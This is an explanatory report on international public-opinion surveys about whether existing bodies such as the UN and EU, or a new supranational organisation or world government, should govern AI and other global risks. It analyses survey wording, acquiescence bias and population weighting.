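# Public opinion on who should govern AI and other dangerous technologies: existing international organisations or a new global body

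## Existing bodies, proposed bodies and how surveys ask about them

When a country builds nuclear weapons, engineers a virus or trains a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system, people elsewhere share the risk without having a say. Governments can try to control such dangers on their own, through international organisations they already belong to, such as the United Nations (UN) and the European Union (EU), or by founding a new organisation with authority over states. Since 2017, pollsters and political scientists have asked people in many countries which of these options they would support. The answers depend a good deal on what respondents think the organisations are and how the question presents the choice.

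International organisations differ most in whether they can bind a member that disagrees. In an intergovernmental organisation, states cooperate but usually keep the right to refuse. The UN mostly works this way. Each of its 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly recommendations that governments can ignore. The main exception is the Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member, though any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them. A supranational organisation can bind even the members that vote no. The usual example is the EU, which passes much of its law by a qualified majority, normally 55% of the member states representing 65% of the population. A government that voted against a law must still apply it, and the EU's court can fine it if it does not.

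Few people outside politics and law use the word "supranational", and survey respondents may well read it as a grander way of saying "international". This is a problem for the Global Challenges Foundation's 2017 question about a new supranational organisation that would make enforceable decisions on global risks.

### What exists for AI in late 2026

The UN has two institutions for AI, neither of which can make binding rules. An advisory group proposed them in September 2024 and the General Assembly created them by consensus in August 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments, companies and others discuss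 policy.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The 40-member Panel presented its first report at the session. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. The Panel's remit lasts only three years, and the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Survey respondents who say "the UN" should govern AI are therefore choosing an organisation that has no AI regulator, only a forum and an expert panel, neither of which existed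 before August 2025.

The United States has shown that a member can easily stand aside from the Dialogue. According to CSIS, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China spoke strongly in favour of a global framework. The United States did not have to send anyone to the Geneva session, but it sent an adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth.

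The EU has gone furthest in making binding rules. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies directly in every member state and covers companies from outside the EU that sell there. Parts of the Act do not apply yet. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU has postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems (such as those used in hiring or policing) by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act complicates survey questions about the EU, because a German respondent is judging an authority that already governs AI in Germany and in which Germany votes, while a Kenyan or Japanese respondent is judging a foreign power.

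The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In June 2026 Albania became the 21st signatory to the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding one of its kind. A state that signs announces an intention, but it is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada among the signatories but only one ratification, which the EU made on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member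 state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

China has founded the newest organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founding members and places WAICO outside the UN system. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. Xinhua's summary of the agreement gives broad aims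 (international cooperation, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair") and mentions no power to inspect laboratories or punish states.

### What people have proposed

Many of the bodies in surveys and policy papers do not exist. Their advocates tend to describe them by analogy, and the analogies imply quite different jobs for them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, is an intergovernmental body with unusually intrusive duties. It sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. An "IAEA for AI" would presumably inspect large data centres or test the most capable models. The IAEA is less powerful than the comparison may suggest, because its inspectors work under agreements that each state has accepted, and a state can withdraw from the agency, as North Korea did in 1994. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva,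 member states pay for shared machines and share the results. A "CERN for AI" would build and study AI systems and would not need to regulate anyone. A respondent could sensibly want one of these and oppose the other, yet both would fit a survey question about "a new international organisation for AI".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested a third model, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates safety standards among national regulators. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported his suggestion alongside an appeal by AI specialists for "red lines", a binding international agreement on minimum safeguards. The specialists did not specify who would enforce it.

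The most recent proposal came from Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a republished UN news report, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that cannot manage this alone. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the deadline as one year. Guterres repeated the request to the Security Council the next day and, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), presented the Panel and the Dialogue as the means of achieving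 this.

Guterres said in Barbados that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for a world in which power is moving to a few companies and individuals. In the same conversation he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead, as the only body where the whole world is represented. These views are compatible, but they do not fit neatly into a questionnaire that offers "the UN" and "a new organisation" as alternatives. The small UN AI Office that Guterres endorsed in 2024 does not fit neatly either, because it would be a new office inside an existing organisation.

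Whether a body counts as existing or new also depends on the date of the survey. A body is existing if it was already operating when the survey took place, whether or not it dealt with AI, and new if it did not exist then and respondents had to imagine or approve it. People who told pollsters in 2023 that the world needed a new AI organisation were not thinking of WAICO, but respondents in 2027 might be, and the location of its headquarters could change their answers.

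### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Pollsters have mainly asked four questions about these organisations: whether people trust them, whether people want them to do more, whether people would create a new one, and which one people would pick if they could have only one. Newspapers often report answers to all four as "support for global governance", but the answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others.

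A respondent might have little trust in the UN because it has failed to stop several wars, but still want it to do more about AI because she blames those failures on a lack of power. She might also approve of a new AI agency. If she could have only one, though, she would choose the UN, because she thinks a new agency would need ten years to hire staff and agree on its rules. These answers are consistent, but a survey that asked only one of the four questions would classify her as a sceptic of the UN, a supporter of it, or a supporter of a new body, depending on the question.

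Trust is the least precise of these ideas, because it can mean that an organisation is honest, competent or on the respondent's side, and most questionnaires do not specify which. Political scientists distinguish it from a legitimacy belief, the view that an institution exercises its authority rightly, which a person can hold while disliking a particular decision. Guterres bases his claim that the UN has legitimacy on its membership. Surveys can investigate the separate question of whether people in different countries agree that it is legitimate.

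"Do more" is also vague because it could mean a larger budget, more meetings or the power to fine a company, and a person may favour the first but strongly oppose the last. Questions about creating a body tend to leave out what it would cost, which countries would control it, and whether it could overrule the respondent's own government, and leaving out these drawbacks makes it easy to approve.

Only a question that asks respondents to choose one option can show whether they prefer an existing body or a new one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of people in a survey approve of a new global body for AI and 80% approve of reforming the UN to do the same job. These results would not show that reform is the more popular option, or that the public wants both, because nobody in the survey had to choose.

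Out of every 100 respondents, 70 approved one proposal and 80 approved the other. That makes 150 approvals, so at least 50 people must have approved both, and at most 70 did. The table shows these two extremes and how the same people might choose if they had to pick one proposal.

| | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 50 | 70 |
| Approve only the new body | 20 | 0 |
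| Approve only UN reform | 30 | 10 |
| Approve neither | 0 | 20 |
| Would pick the new body if they had to choose | 20 to 70 | 0 to 90 |

In the first column, the 20 people who approve only the new body would pick it, and the 30 who approve only reform would pick reform. The other 50 could pick either, so the original percentages are compatible with any result from 70 to 30 for the new body to 80 to 20 for reform. The range is wider still in the second column, because the 20 people who wanted neither must also pick one.

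### How the design of a survey affects the answers

A forced-choice question makes people pick one option over another. It reveals preferences that separate yes/no questions hide, but it doesn't show how much people like what they pick. Someone who detests both options can give the same answer as someone who is delighted with one of them. The result also depends on how the pollster divides up the list. Suppose 60% of people would rather use an existing body and 40% would rather have a new one. If the list offers "the UN", "the EU" and "a new organisation", the 60% may split into 35% for the UN and 25% for the EU, and the new organisation would come first with 40% even though most people prefer an existing body.

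Yes/no and agree/disagree questions suffer from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some respondents are being polite, and others are tired or have no opinion. The effect is simple to work out under simple assumptions. Let a share *a* of respondents agree with anything, and let the rest answer sincerely, with a share *s* of them in favour of a new body. The survey will then record agreement of

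*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

If a fifth of people agree with any statement and the rest are evenly divided on whether the world needs a new body, 60% will agree that it does (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6), which looks like majority support. The opposite statement, "the world does not need a new body", would also get 60% from a similar group. The two figures add up to 120%, and the 20 points above 100 are due to acquiescence. Real cases are messier, since some people answer "don't know" and two statements are rarely exact opposites. Survey researchers have also found that acquiescence is stronger in some countries than in others, so a ranking of countries by support for a new organisation may partly reflect how readily people in each country agree with statements in general.

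That comparison of two statements is a small survey experiment. Researchers split the sample at random, show each group a different wording or set of facts, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from what they were shown. Suppose 64% of 1,000 people approve of "a new agency" and 55% of another 1,000 approve of "a new UN agency". The nine-point gap is larger than the margin of error of about four points, so the word "UN" lowered approval. The experiment does not show which figure is the public's real opinion, and the public may not have one. Conjoint experiments extend the method by varying several features of a proposal at once.

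"Don't know" is a legitimate answer when a survey asks about an institution that most people have never thought about. If 40% say yes to a new body, 30% say no and 30% say they don't know, a pollster can report 40% support, or drop the undecided and report 57% (40 divided by 70). Some questionnaires offer no "don't know" option, so people without a view have to guess or skip the question. Many will choose whichever answer sounds more agreeable, so acquiescence again affects the results. Differences in how surveys handle "don't know" can alone produce a gap of 15 or 20 points between them.

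Survey results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the researchers draw addresses or telephone numbers at random. This justifies the usual margin of error, about three percentage points either way for 1,000 people. Most online polls instead use panels of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments. The polling company sets quotas so that the sample matches the country in age, sex and region, and in rich countries the results are often close to those of a probability sample. But quotas cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. Where much of the population is offline, a panel mostly reaches people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population, and who have probably used AI more. A figure for "India" or "Nigeria" from such a panel describes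 the part of the country that is online. An experiment that randomly assigns panel members to different question wordings can still give a sound estimate of how the wording affects their answers, even where the overall level of support is unreliable.

The result of a survey that covers several countries also depends on how the countries are combined. Suppose that support for a new body is 40% in a country of 1,000 million people, 70% in a country of 80 million and 75% in a country of 20 million. The median, or middle result, is 70%, and the simple average is about 62%. Both count each country equally. Weighting the countries by population lowers the figure to 43%, because the largest country has about nine-tenths of the people. The first two figures describe opinion in a typical country of the three, while the last describes their combined population. A claim about "most people" therefore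 needs the population-weighted figure, which is below half in this example.

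## The Global Challenges Foundation surveys on a new supranational organisation

The investor László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden at the end of 2011 (Global Challenges Foundation, 2014). It has since paid for four international surveys on global risks, in 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2020. In the last three, pollsters asked people in eight to ten countries whether the world should create a new supranational organisation to deal with such risks, and about seven in ten said yes each time.

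The Foundation has a stake in that answer. Its report *12 Risks with infinite impact* said that the greatest threats to humanity appear "insurmountable without an international body with decision-making mandate". In 2017 it was also offering 5 million dollars in prizes for new models of global governance. China Daily's *Worried citizens to world leaders* (2017) carried the Foundation's announcement of that year's survey results, which included a reminder of the closing date for the prizes. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the Foundation hired outside polling companies to run the surveys. The 2017 pollster published its results in enough detail for anyone to check them.

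### What ComRes asked in 2017

For *Global Challenges Foundation* (2017), the British company ComRes interviewed 8,101 adults aged 64 or under online between 27 April and 10 May 2017, about 1,000 each in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. ComRes weighted each national sample by age, gender and region but not by education, and more than half of the respondents were in the highest of its three education groups. This probably matters little here, because support for a new body was 75% in the highest group, 66% in the middle one and 69% in the lowest. A better balance would have lowered total support by only a percentage point or two.

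In Question 11, ComRes defined a supranational organisation as an international body of member countries that "does not replace national governments, but places global interests above that of nation-states". It gave the EU, NATO and the UN as examples, then asked whether a new one should exist "to make enforceable global decisions to address global risks".

The definition is loose because it omits the power to bind a member that disagrees. Of the three examples, only the EU regularly binds members in this way. NATO decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It is also odd to say that NATO, a military alliance, puts global interests above those of its members.

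The wording may well have reassured people. Germany in 2017 belonged to all three organisations and still had its own parliament, taxes and army, so Germans had little reason to fear a new body described as similar and not replacing their government. The examples could also have put some people off. Britain had voted to leave the EU ten months earlier, and a comparison with NATO was unlikely to win support in China. ComRes gave everyone the same text, so nobody can tell how much the wording raised or lowered support.

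The question's position in the survey probably also increased support for the new body. Respondents had already gone through a list of possible catastrophes and considered whether "nearly 200 sovereign states" could make the necessary decisions. ComRes did not tell them what the organisation would cost, how its members would vote or what would happen to a country that disobeyed.

Respondents could answer "yes, definitely", "yes, maybe", "no, probably not", "no, definitely not" or "don't know". These options are lopsided, since "maybe" takes less conviction than "probably not". A person with no opinion who wanted to be agreeable would naturally choose "yes, maybe", and ComRes would count that as a yes.

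### The 2017 answers

Overall, 71% said yes, 21% said no and 8% didn't know. Most of the yes answers were tentative, with 40% of respondents saying "maybe" and 31% "definitely". Only 6% said "definitely not".

The table shows the results by country, in percentages, with answers to four other questions from the same survey. Some rows appear to be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

| | New body: definitely | New body: maybe | New body: all yes | Confident in the UN | UN needs reform | Present system capable | Would give up some sovereignty |
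|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46 | 38 | 84 | 82 | 94 | 78 | 77 |
| China | 31 | 47 | 78 | 58 | 88 | 76 | 47 |
| South Africa | 43 | 32 | 76 | 73 | 89 | 57 | 79 |
| Brazil | 31 | 38 | 69 | 71 | 92 | 51 | 69 |
| Britain | 25 | 44 | 69 | 52 | 79 | 43 | 54 |
| United States | 26 | 40 | 67 | 55 | 81 | 52 | 50 |
| Australia | 27 | 38 | 65 | 46 | 79 | 38 | 49 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 62 | 46 | 81 | 35 | 47 |
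| All | 31 | 40 | 71 | 60 | 85 | 54 | 59 |

Support ranged from 62% in Germany to 84% in India, and "definitely" was a more common answer than "maybe" only in India and South Africa. Each country has about equal weight in the overall figure of 71%, and the median is 69%. Weighting by population would raise the overall figure to roughly 78%, because China and India have most of the surveyed countries' combined population. That figure would be less reliable, though, because the survey was online and most Indians were offline in 2017.

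Most people were confident in the UN, so a loss of faith in it did not seem to be why they wanted a new body. When ComRes asked which institutions could respond effectively to global risks, the UN came first of six, with 60% confident in it and 36% not. National governments did worse, with 46% confident and 51% not. Regional bodies such as the EU had the confidence of 48%, as did charities and other non-governmental organisations.

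Even so, 85% said the UN needed reform to address global risks better. This would be hard to reject, since reform could mean anything from giving the UN an army to halving its budget, and only 65 of 8,101 respondents answered "definitely not". When ComRes asked who should be doing more, large majorities also named national governments (76%) and the UN (69%), according to China Daily.

Opinion was more divided on whether the present system of sovereign states could make the decisions that global risks require, with 54% thinking it could and 40% thinking it could not. Since 71% wanted a new organisation, many people must have wanted one even though they thought the existing system could make these decisions.

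### Wanting both, or agreeing with everything

The tables also show how the same people answered the questions on UN reform and on a new body. The bottom row is the totals minus the other two rows, and some sums are off by one or two because of weighting.

| | UN needs reform | UN does not need reform | Don't know about reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a new body | 5,287 | 291 | 187 |
| Does not want a new body | 1,291 | 278 | 99 |
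| Doesn't know about a new body | 337 | 33 | 299 |

So 5,287 people, or 65% of the sample, said yes to both. Much of this overlap reflects how popular each proposal was on its own, rather than a link between them. If the two answers were unrelated, 61% of the sample (0.712 × 0.854 = 0.608), or about 4,920 people, would still have said yes to both, which is only some 365 fewer than the actual figure.

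It also doesn't show which of the two proposals people prefer. Of the 7,394 people who approved at least one of them, 479 approved only the new body, 1,628 approved only UN reform, and 5,287 approved both. If all of them had been forced to choose, the new body could have won anywhere from 6% to 78% of them, depending on what those who approved both preferred. Those who approved just one proposal favoured reform by more than three to one. This is only weak evidence that reform would win, because people had to accept so little to approve it.

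One obvious explanation for the 5,287 is that they really did want both. Consistent with this, 77% of people who were confident in the UN supported a new body, compared with 65% of those who were not. If people wanted a new body mainly to replace a failed UN, support should have been higher among those without confidence in the UN. Indians were especially likely both to trust the UN and to want a new body, but the mix of countries accounts for only about three of the twelve percentage points between the groups.

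The other explanation is acquiescence, and there are also signs of it. Support for a new body was also higher among people who were confident in national governments (77%, against 69% of those who were not) and in businesses (77% against 70%). Most surprisingly, it was 79% among those who thought the present system capable and 67% among those who thought it incapable, although one would expect people who are satisfied with the existing system to see less need for a new organisation.

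The countries show the same pattern. India, China and South Africa had the highest shares saying yes to both the present system and a new body, and Australia and Germany had the lowest. The correlation between the two sets of national figures is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. People in some countries may be more hopeful about all institutions, but a greater readiness to say yes to survey questions would produce the same result, so the ranking of countries is weak evidence of who wants a new body most.

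The majority itself is harder to explain by automatic agreement. Anyone who agrees with everything would have said both that the present system was capable and that the world needed a new body, as 3,434 people did. If all of them are excluded, 50% of the remaining 4,667 people still wanted a new body, 36% did not and 14% didn't know. This excludes far too many people, because many of the 3,434 surely meant what they said.

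A milder assumption is that automatic agreement explains only the gap between the 79% and the 67%. Let *A* be the number of people who agree with everything. They all belong to the 4,372 who called the present system capable, and the others in that group are assumed to support a new body at the same rate as people who called the system incapable (66.5%). Then

*A* + 0.665 × (4,372 − *A*) = 3,434,

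which gives an *A* of about 1,570, or 19% of the sample. Without these people, support for a new body falls from 71% to 64%.

Respondents who said no to another question, and so did not agree with everything, also favoured a new body. The 3,254 who called the present system incapable wanted one by 67% to 26%, though they had a good reason to. The 1,074 who said they did not consider themselves global citizens had less reason, but still favoured one by 55% to 35%.

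Acquiescence therefore probably added several points to the result without creating the majority. But these checks detect only people who say yes to everything, so they miss anyone who reads each question carefully and then says "maybe" to a pleasant idea presented without drawbacks.

### Giving up sovereignty

ComRes came closer to stating what countries would have to give up when it asked respondents to choose between two opposing statements, rather than agree or disagree with one. They could say that they would let their country surrender part of its sovereignty if this might help the world deal with such risks, or that they would refuse even then. 59% were willing, 26% were unwilling and 15% didn't know.

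That is a majority, but it is twelve points below support for the new body, even though the statement assumed that the sacrifice might help. Of the 5,766 people who wanted a new body, 1,342 would not give up any sovereignty. It is difficult to see how an organisation could enforce decisions on a country that had kept all its sovereignty. Perhaps these people believed the promise about national governments, or imagined that the body would enforce its decisions only on other countries. In all, 3,773 people, or 47% of the sample, wanted the body and were willing to give up some sovereignty. That share is probably a better measure of support in the survey for a supranational organisation in the strict sense than the 71% who wanted the new body.

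The gap was widest in China, where 78% wanted a new body and 47% would give up some sovereignty. In South Africa, slightly more people would give up sovereignty than wanted the new body.

People also opposed the idea for reasons other than sovereignty. Of the 1,668 people who did not want a new body, 46% were willing to give up some sovereignty and 39% were not. Some may have thought the world already had enough organisations, and 77% of the group wanted to reform the UN.

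The Week's *Is a world government the answer to global issues?* reported the 84% in India as support for "a world government", although ComRes had told respondents that the body would not replace national governments. In Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2020), Andreas Bummel, who campaigns for a world parliament, wrote that an organisation with binding global powers would arguably be a world government even if it dealt with only a few issues. He may be right, but people who approve of the organisation as ComRes described it might not approve of it if it were called a world government. A later 17-country study asked about a world government directly.

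### From 2014 to 2020

In 2017 the Foundation announced that American support for "this kind of organization" had risen from 49% in 2014 to 67%. This would be a large change in three years on a subject that few people think about. But the Foundation described the earlier survey only as "similar", and a different company, TNS, had run it, according to the page for the Global Challenges Foundation's *The Pulse of International Sentiment* (2014). A new pollster usually means a new panel of respondents, and often new wording or answer options, so the 18-point rise is weak evidence that Americans changed their minds.

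Another 2014 question is more useful because it named something specific to enforce. TNS asked people in nine countries whether there should be "enforceable international decisions to stop population growth". Only 53% said yes and 40% said no, according to Dodson's *Public believes population growth negative, risky, and requiring international attention*. Majorities in Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa were in favour, but most people in the United States, Germany, Poland and Sweden were not. Population control is an unusually sensitive subject, so support for enforcing rules on nuclear weapons or AI could be much higher. Still, this suggests that some people who approve of enforceable decisions on "global risks" would object once they heard what the decisions were.

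The later surveys appear to show a slow decline in support for both proposals.

| | Pollster | Countries | Respondents | Type of decision | Want a new body | Want UN reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ComRes | 8 | 8,101 | "enforceable" | 71% | 85% |
| 2018 | ComRes | 10 | 10,030 | "enforceable" | 69% | 82% |
| 2020 | Novus | 10 | 10,154 | "binding" | 67% | 77% |

ComRes carried out the 2018 survey online between 16 and 27 April, again among adults aged 18 to 64, and added Russia and Sweden to the countries surveyed. Savanta (2018), which now publishes the ComRes polls, names the client as Weber Shandwick, a public relations firm acting for the Foundation. The question again included the word "enforceable".

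The share of people who thought the existing system capable rose that year by ten points in Brazil, by seven each in China, South Africa and Australia, and by five in India, but fell by three in the United States, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey on global governance finds continued support for supranational decision-making*. Overall support for a new body barely changed. This is consistent with the 2017 tables, where people did not treat the existing system and a new organisation as alternatives.

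In 2020 the Foundation switched to Novus, which asked about "binding global decisions on how to manage global risks" rather than enforceable ones. A country has a duty to follow a binding decision, but the decision is enforceable only if somebody can make the country comply. UN Security Council resolutions are often binding but not enforceable. Novus also said that the new organisation would put global interests first only on certain "defined issues". Both changes make the proposal a little milder, so one might have expected support to rise.

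Instead the average slipped to 67%, at least partly because the survey had added Sweden and Russia. Democracy Without Borders gives the 2020 figures for five of the ten countries: India 89%, China 80%, South Africa 79%, Brazil 73% and Sweden, the lowest, 51%. The first four had all risen since 2017. An average of 67% across ten countries means that their percentages add up to about 670, or 619 without Sweden. Russia's figure must have been between Sweden's 51% and Brazil's 73%, so the average for the eight countries from the 2017 survey was between 68% and 71%, compared with 71% in 2017. Support in those eight countries fell by about three points at most and may not have fallen at all.

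The same arithmetic suggests that support in rich and poorer countries diverged. Average support in Australia, Germany, Britain and the United States was 66% in 2017 and must have been between about 56% and 62% in 2020, while support rose by two to five points in each of the other four countries. The change of pollster and wording could have caused some of this, so we can't safely conclude that Western opinion turned against a new body. Opinion may still have changed within countries even though the overall figures were steady.

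### Where AI ranked among the threats

In 2017, ComRes showed people a list of seven threats: climate change, other environmental damage, political violence leading to war, weapons of mass destruction, epidemics, population growth and AI. It described AI as something that "could gain superhuman knowledge and make independent decisions" which might endanger humanity. ComRes asked whether each threat could be a global catastrophic risk, meaning an event that might affect at least a tenth of the world's population, and then how urgently each needed a response.

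Savanta's *Global Challenges Foundation Global Risks Survey* (2017) reports that the top three threats for urgency were weapons of mass destruction (62%), political violence (57%) and climate change (56%). AI was not among them. The next year, the two threats connected with war scored 64% and 61%.

In 2020 a majority in all ten countries called AI a potential catastrophic risk, according to Opulens' *Global Risk Society* (2020). Majorities said the same about every other threat that Opulens lists, including extreme poverty, so the result is weak evidence of particular concern about AI. People who call something a catastrophic risk also do not necessarily think it needs an urgent response. In 2018, for example, 70% of respondents called population growth a catastrophic risk but only 23% thought it needed an urgent response, according to Population Matters' *Global risks*. All of these surveys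 took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when most people had never talked to a capable AI system.

People surveyed in 2018 mainly wanted a new organisation to deal with older dangers. Common Dreams' *Global Survey Reveals Six in Ten People Think World More Dangerous Place* (2018) reports that 30% named weapons of mass destruction as a threat that called for a new organisation, 20% named political violence and 16% named climate change (23% in Sweden). AI ranked below both war-related threats. Governments founded the UN to prevent war, so many respondents may have wanted an organisation that would do the UN's existing work more effectively.

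Hansson reports in *Survey shows the general public is ready for discussions about population* that, in most of the countries in the 2020 survey, respondents ranked existing bodies such as the UN, the EU or NATO as the most suitable to deal with the threat of population growth. Hansson does not list the alternatives, so it is unclear whether a new body was one of them. But a large majority of the same respondents approved of a new organisation when Novus asked about it on its own.

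## Experiments on world government and United Nations reform

In its 2017 survey, ComRes told respondents that the new organisation would not replace their national governments. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, the political scientists Ghassim and Pauli (2024) left out this assurance for some respondents and called the body a "world government". After testing the questions on 501 Americans in 2017, they surveyed almost 42,000 people online in 17 countries. They started with Britain in 2018, then added Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019 and ten more countries in 2021.

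### Four ways to describe a world government

In each country, Ghassim and Pauli randomly split respondents into groups and showed each group one version of the proposal. One group read only about "the establishment of a world government". They left this version vague on purpose, so that people would read their own hopes and fears into it. Another group read that the government would be democratic and represent people "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation".

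Other respondents read that the world government would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues", such as climate change, poverty and peace between countries, while national governments would keep control of everything else. The fullest version combined this division of powers with the elections. In 2021 Ghassim and Pauli also tested versions that named the coronavirus pandemic instead of those three issues. None of the versions mentioned AI, and the last interviews took place more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

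Respondents chose one of six answers, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral answer. The table gives the results in percentages. The last two columns weight countries equally. Some published figures differ by a point because of rounding.

| Version | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population | Strongly support | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
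| Unspecified | 48 | 58 | 9 | 19 |
| Democratic | 68 | 71 | 18 | 10 |
| Limited to global issues | 67 | 69 | 15 | 10 |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69 | 72 | 17 | 9 |
| Limited to issues like the pandemic (2021 only) | 64 | 69 | 13 | 10 |
| Democratic and limited to issues like the pandemic (2021 only) | 72 | 74 | 14 | 7 |

With countries weighted equally, the bare proposal narrowly failed, and either description raised support by about 20 points. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the descriptions must have caused the difference. Acquiescence may have inflated every figure in the table, but to a similar degree, so it can't explain the gap.

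The two descriptions together raised support hardly more than either one alone. If each had added its 20 points separately, support for the combined version would have been 87%, but it was 69%. Perhaps both descriptions ease the same fear. Ghassim and Pauli expected the words "world government" to make people think of a global tyranny, which Kant called a "soulless despotism", and a promise of either elections or limited powers would make that less likely. Another possible explanation is that about three in ten people oppose any world government, however it is described.

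The "global issues" description is hard to interpret because it gives the government real power, names popular purposes for it and protects national governments from it, and people could have liked any of these. The democratic version is easier to interpret. It put no limit on what the government could do and still gained 20 points, so the prospect of elections, or at least the word "democratic", was enough to increase support.

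Much of this support was mild. For the fullest version, 28% of people chose "somewhat support" and 14% "somewhat oppose", and many of them might have preferred a neutral answer if the survey had offered one. *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026), published by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, reports a survey that did. In September 2025 the polling company Nira Data asked more than 117,000 people in 101 countries on the group's behalf about a "citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". A third neither supported nor opposed the idea, while 40% were in favour and 27% against. Among people who took a side, 60% were in favour. The comparison is rough because a parliament is not a government, but Ghassim and Pauli's 69% would probably have been a good deal lower with a neutral option.

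### What population weighting changes

Weighting by population raises support for the unspecified world government from just under half to 58%. Support for the other versions changes by only a few points, so the descriptions seem to matter less, adding 11 to 14 points instead of about 20.

This happens because China and India have two-thirds of the 17 countries' combined population. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed 2,297 people in those two countries, or about 570 for each version if the groups were equal in size. The finding that most people would accept even an undefined world government therefore depends heavily on about 570 members of Chinese and Indian online panels. The equal-weight figures depend less on these two countries, although they count Hungary's 10 million people as much as India's 1,380 million.

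The results for the pandemic versions also need adjusting, because Ghassim and Pauli used those versions only in 2021, when the survey left out the three most sceptical countries (the United States, Russia and Argentina). In the ten countries surveyed that year, support averaged about 74% for the fullest version with climate change, poverty and peace, and 72% for the equivalent pandemic version. So replacing one set of familiar dangers with another made little difference, even when the new set included an emergency that was killing people at the time. It is much less certain that naming AI would have drawn as much support in 2021, since most people then had no experience of a danger from it.

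### The United States and everyone else

This table gives each country's response to the fullest version, in percentages, along with its income per head and its Freedom House score for political rights and civil liberties. Some of the support figures may be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

| | Support | Strongly support | Strongly oppose | Income per head (US$) | Freedom score (0 to 100) |
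|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 82 | 25 | 3 | 3,548 | 18 |
| India | 80 | 34 | 5 | 1,901 | 67 |
| Indonesia | 80 | 13 | 3 | 3,870 | 59 |
| Kenya | 79 | 33 | 6 | 1,838 | 48 |
| Colombia | 77 | 20 | 8 | 5,333 | 65 |
| South Korea | 77 | 8 | 3 | 31,489 | 83 |
| Hungary | 75 | 14 | 7 | 15,899 | 69 |
| Turkey | 73 | 20 | 4 | 8,538 | 32 |
| China | 71 | 6 | 4 | 10,500 | 11 |
| Spain | 70 | 22 | 9 | 27,063 | 94 |
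| Australia | 68 | 13 | 10 | 51,812 | 97 |
| Canada | 67 | 15 | 11 | 43,258 | 98 |
| France | 67 | 9 | 6 | 39,030 | 90 |
| Britain | 64 | 14 | 12 | 40,285 | 94 |
| Argentina | 58 | 17 | 16 | 8,442 | 84 |
| Russia | 56 | 14 | 15 | 10,127 | 20 |
| United States | 45 | 12 | 24 | 63,544 | 86 |

Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries opposed the unspecified world government, but the United States was the only country where no version won a majority. The descriptions raised American support too, from 30% for the unspecified version to 45% for the most fully described one, but it started from a much lower level.

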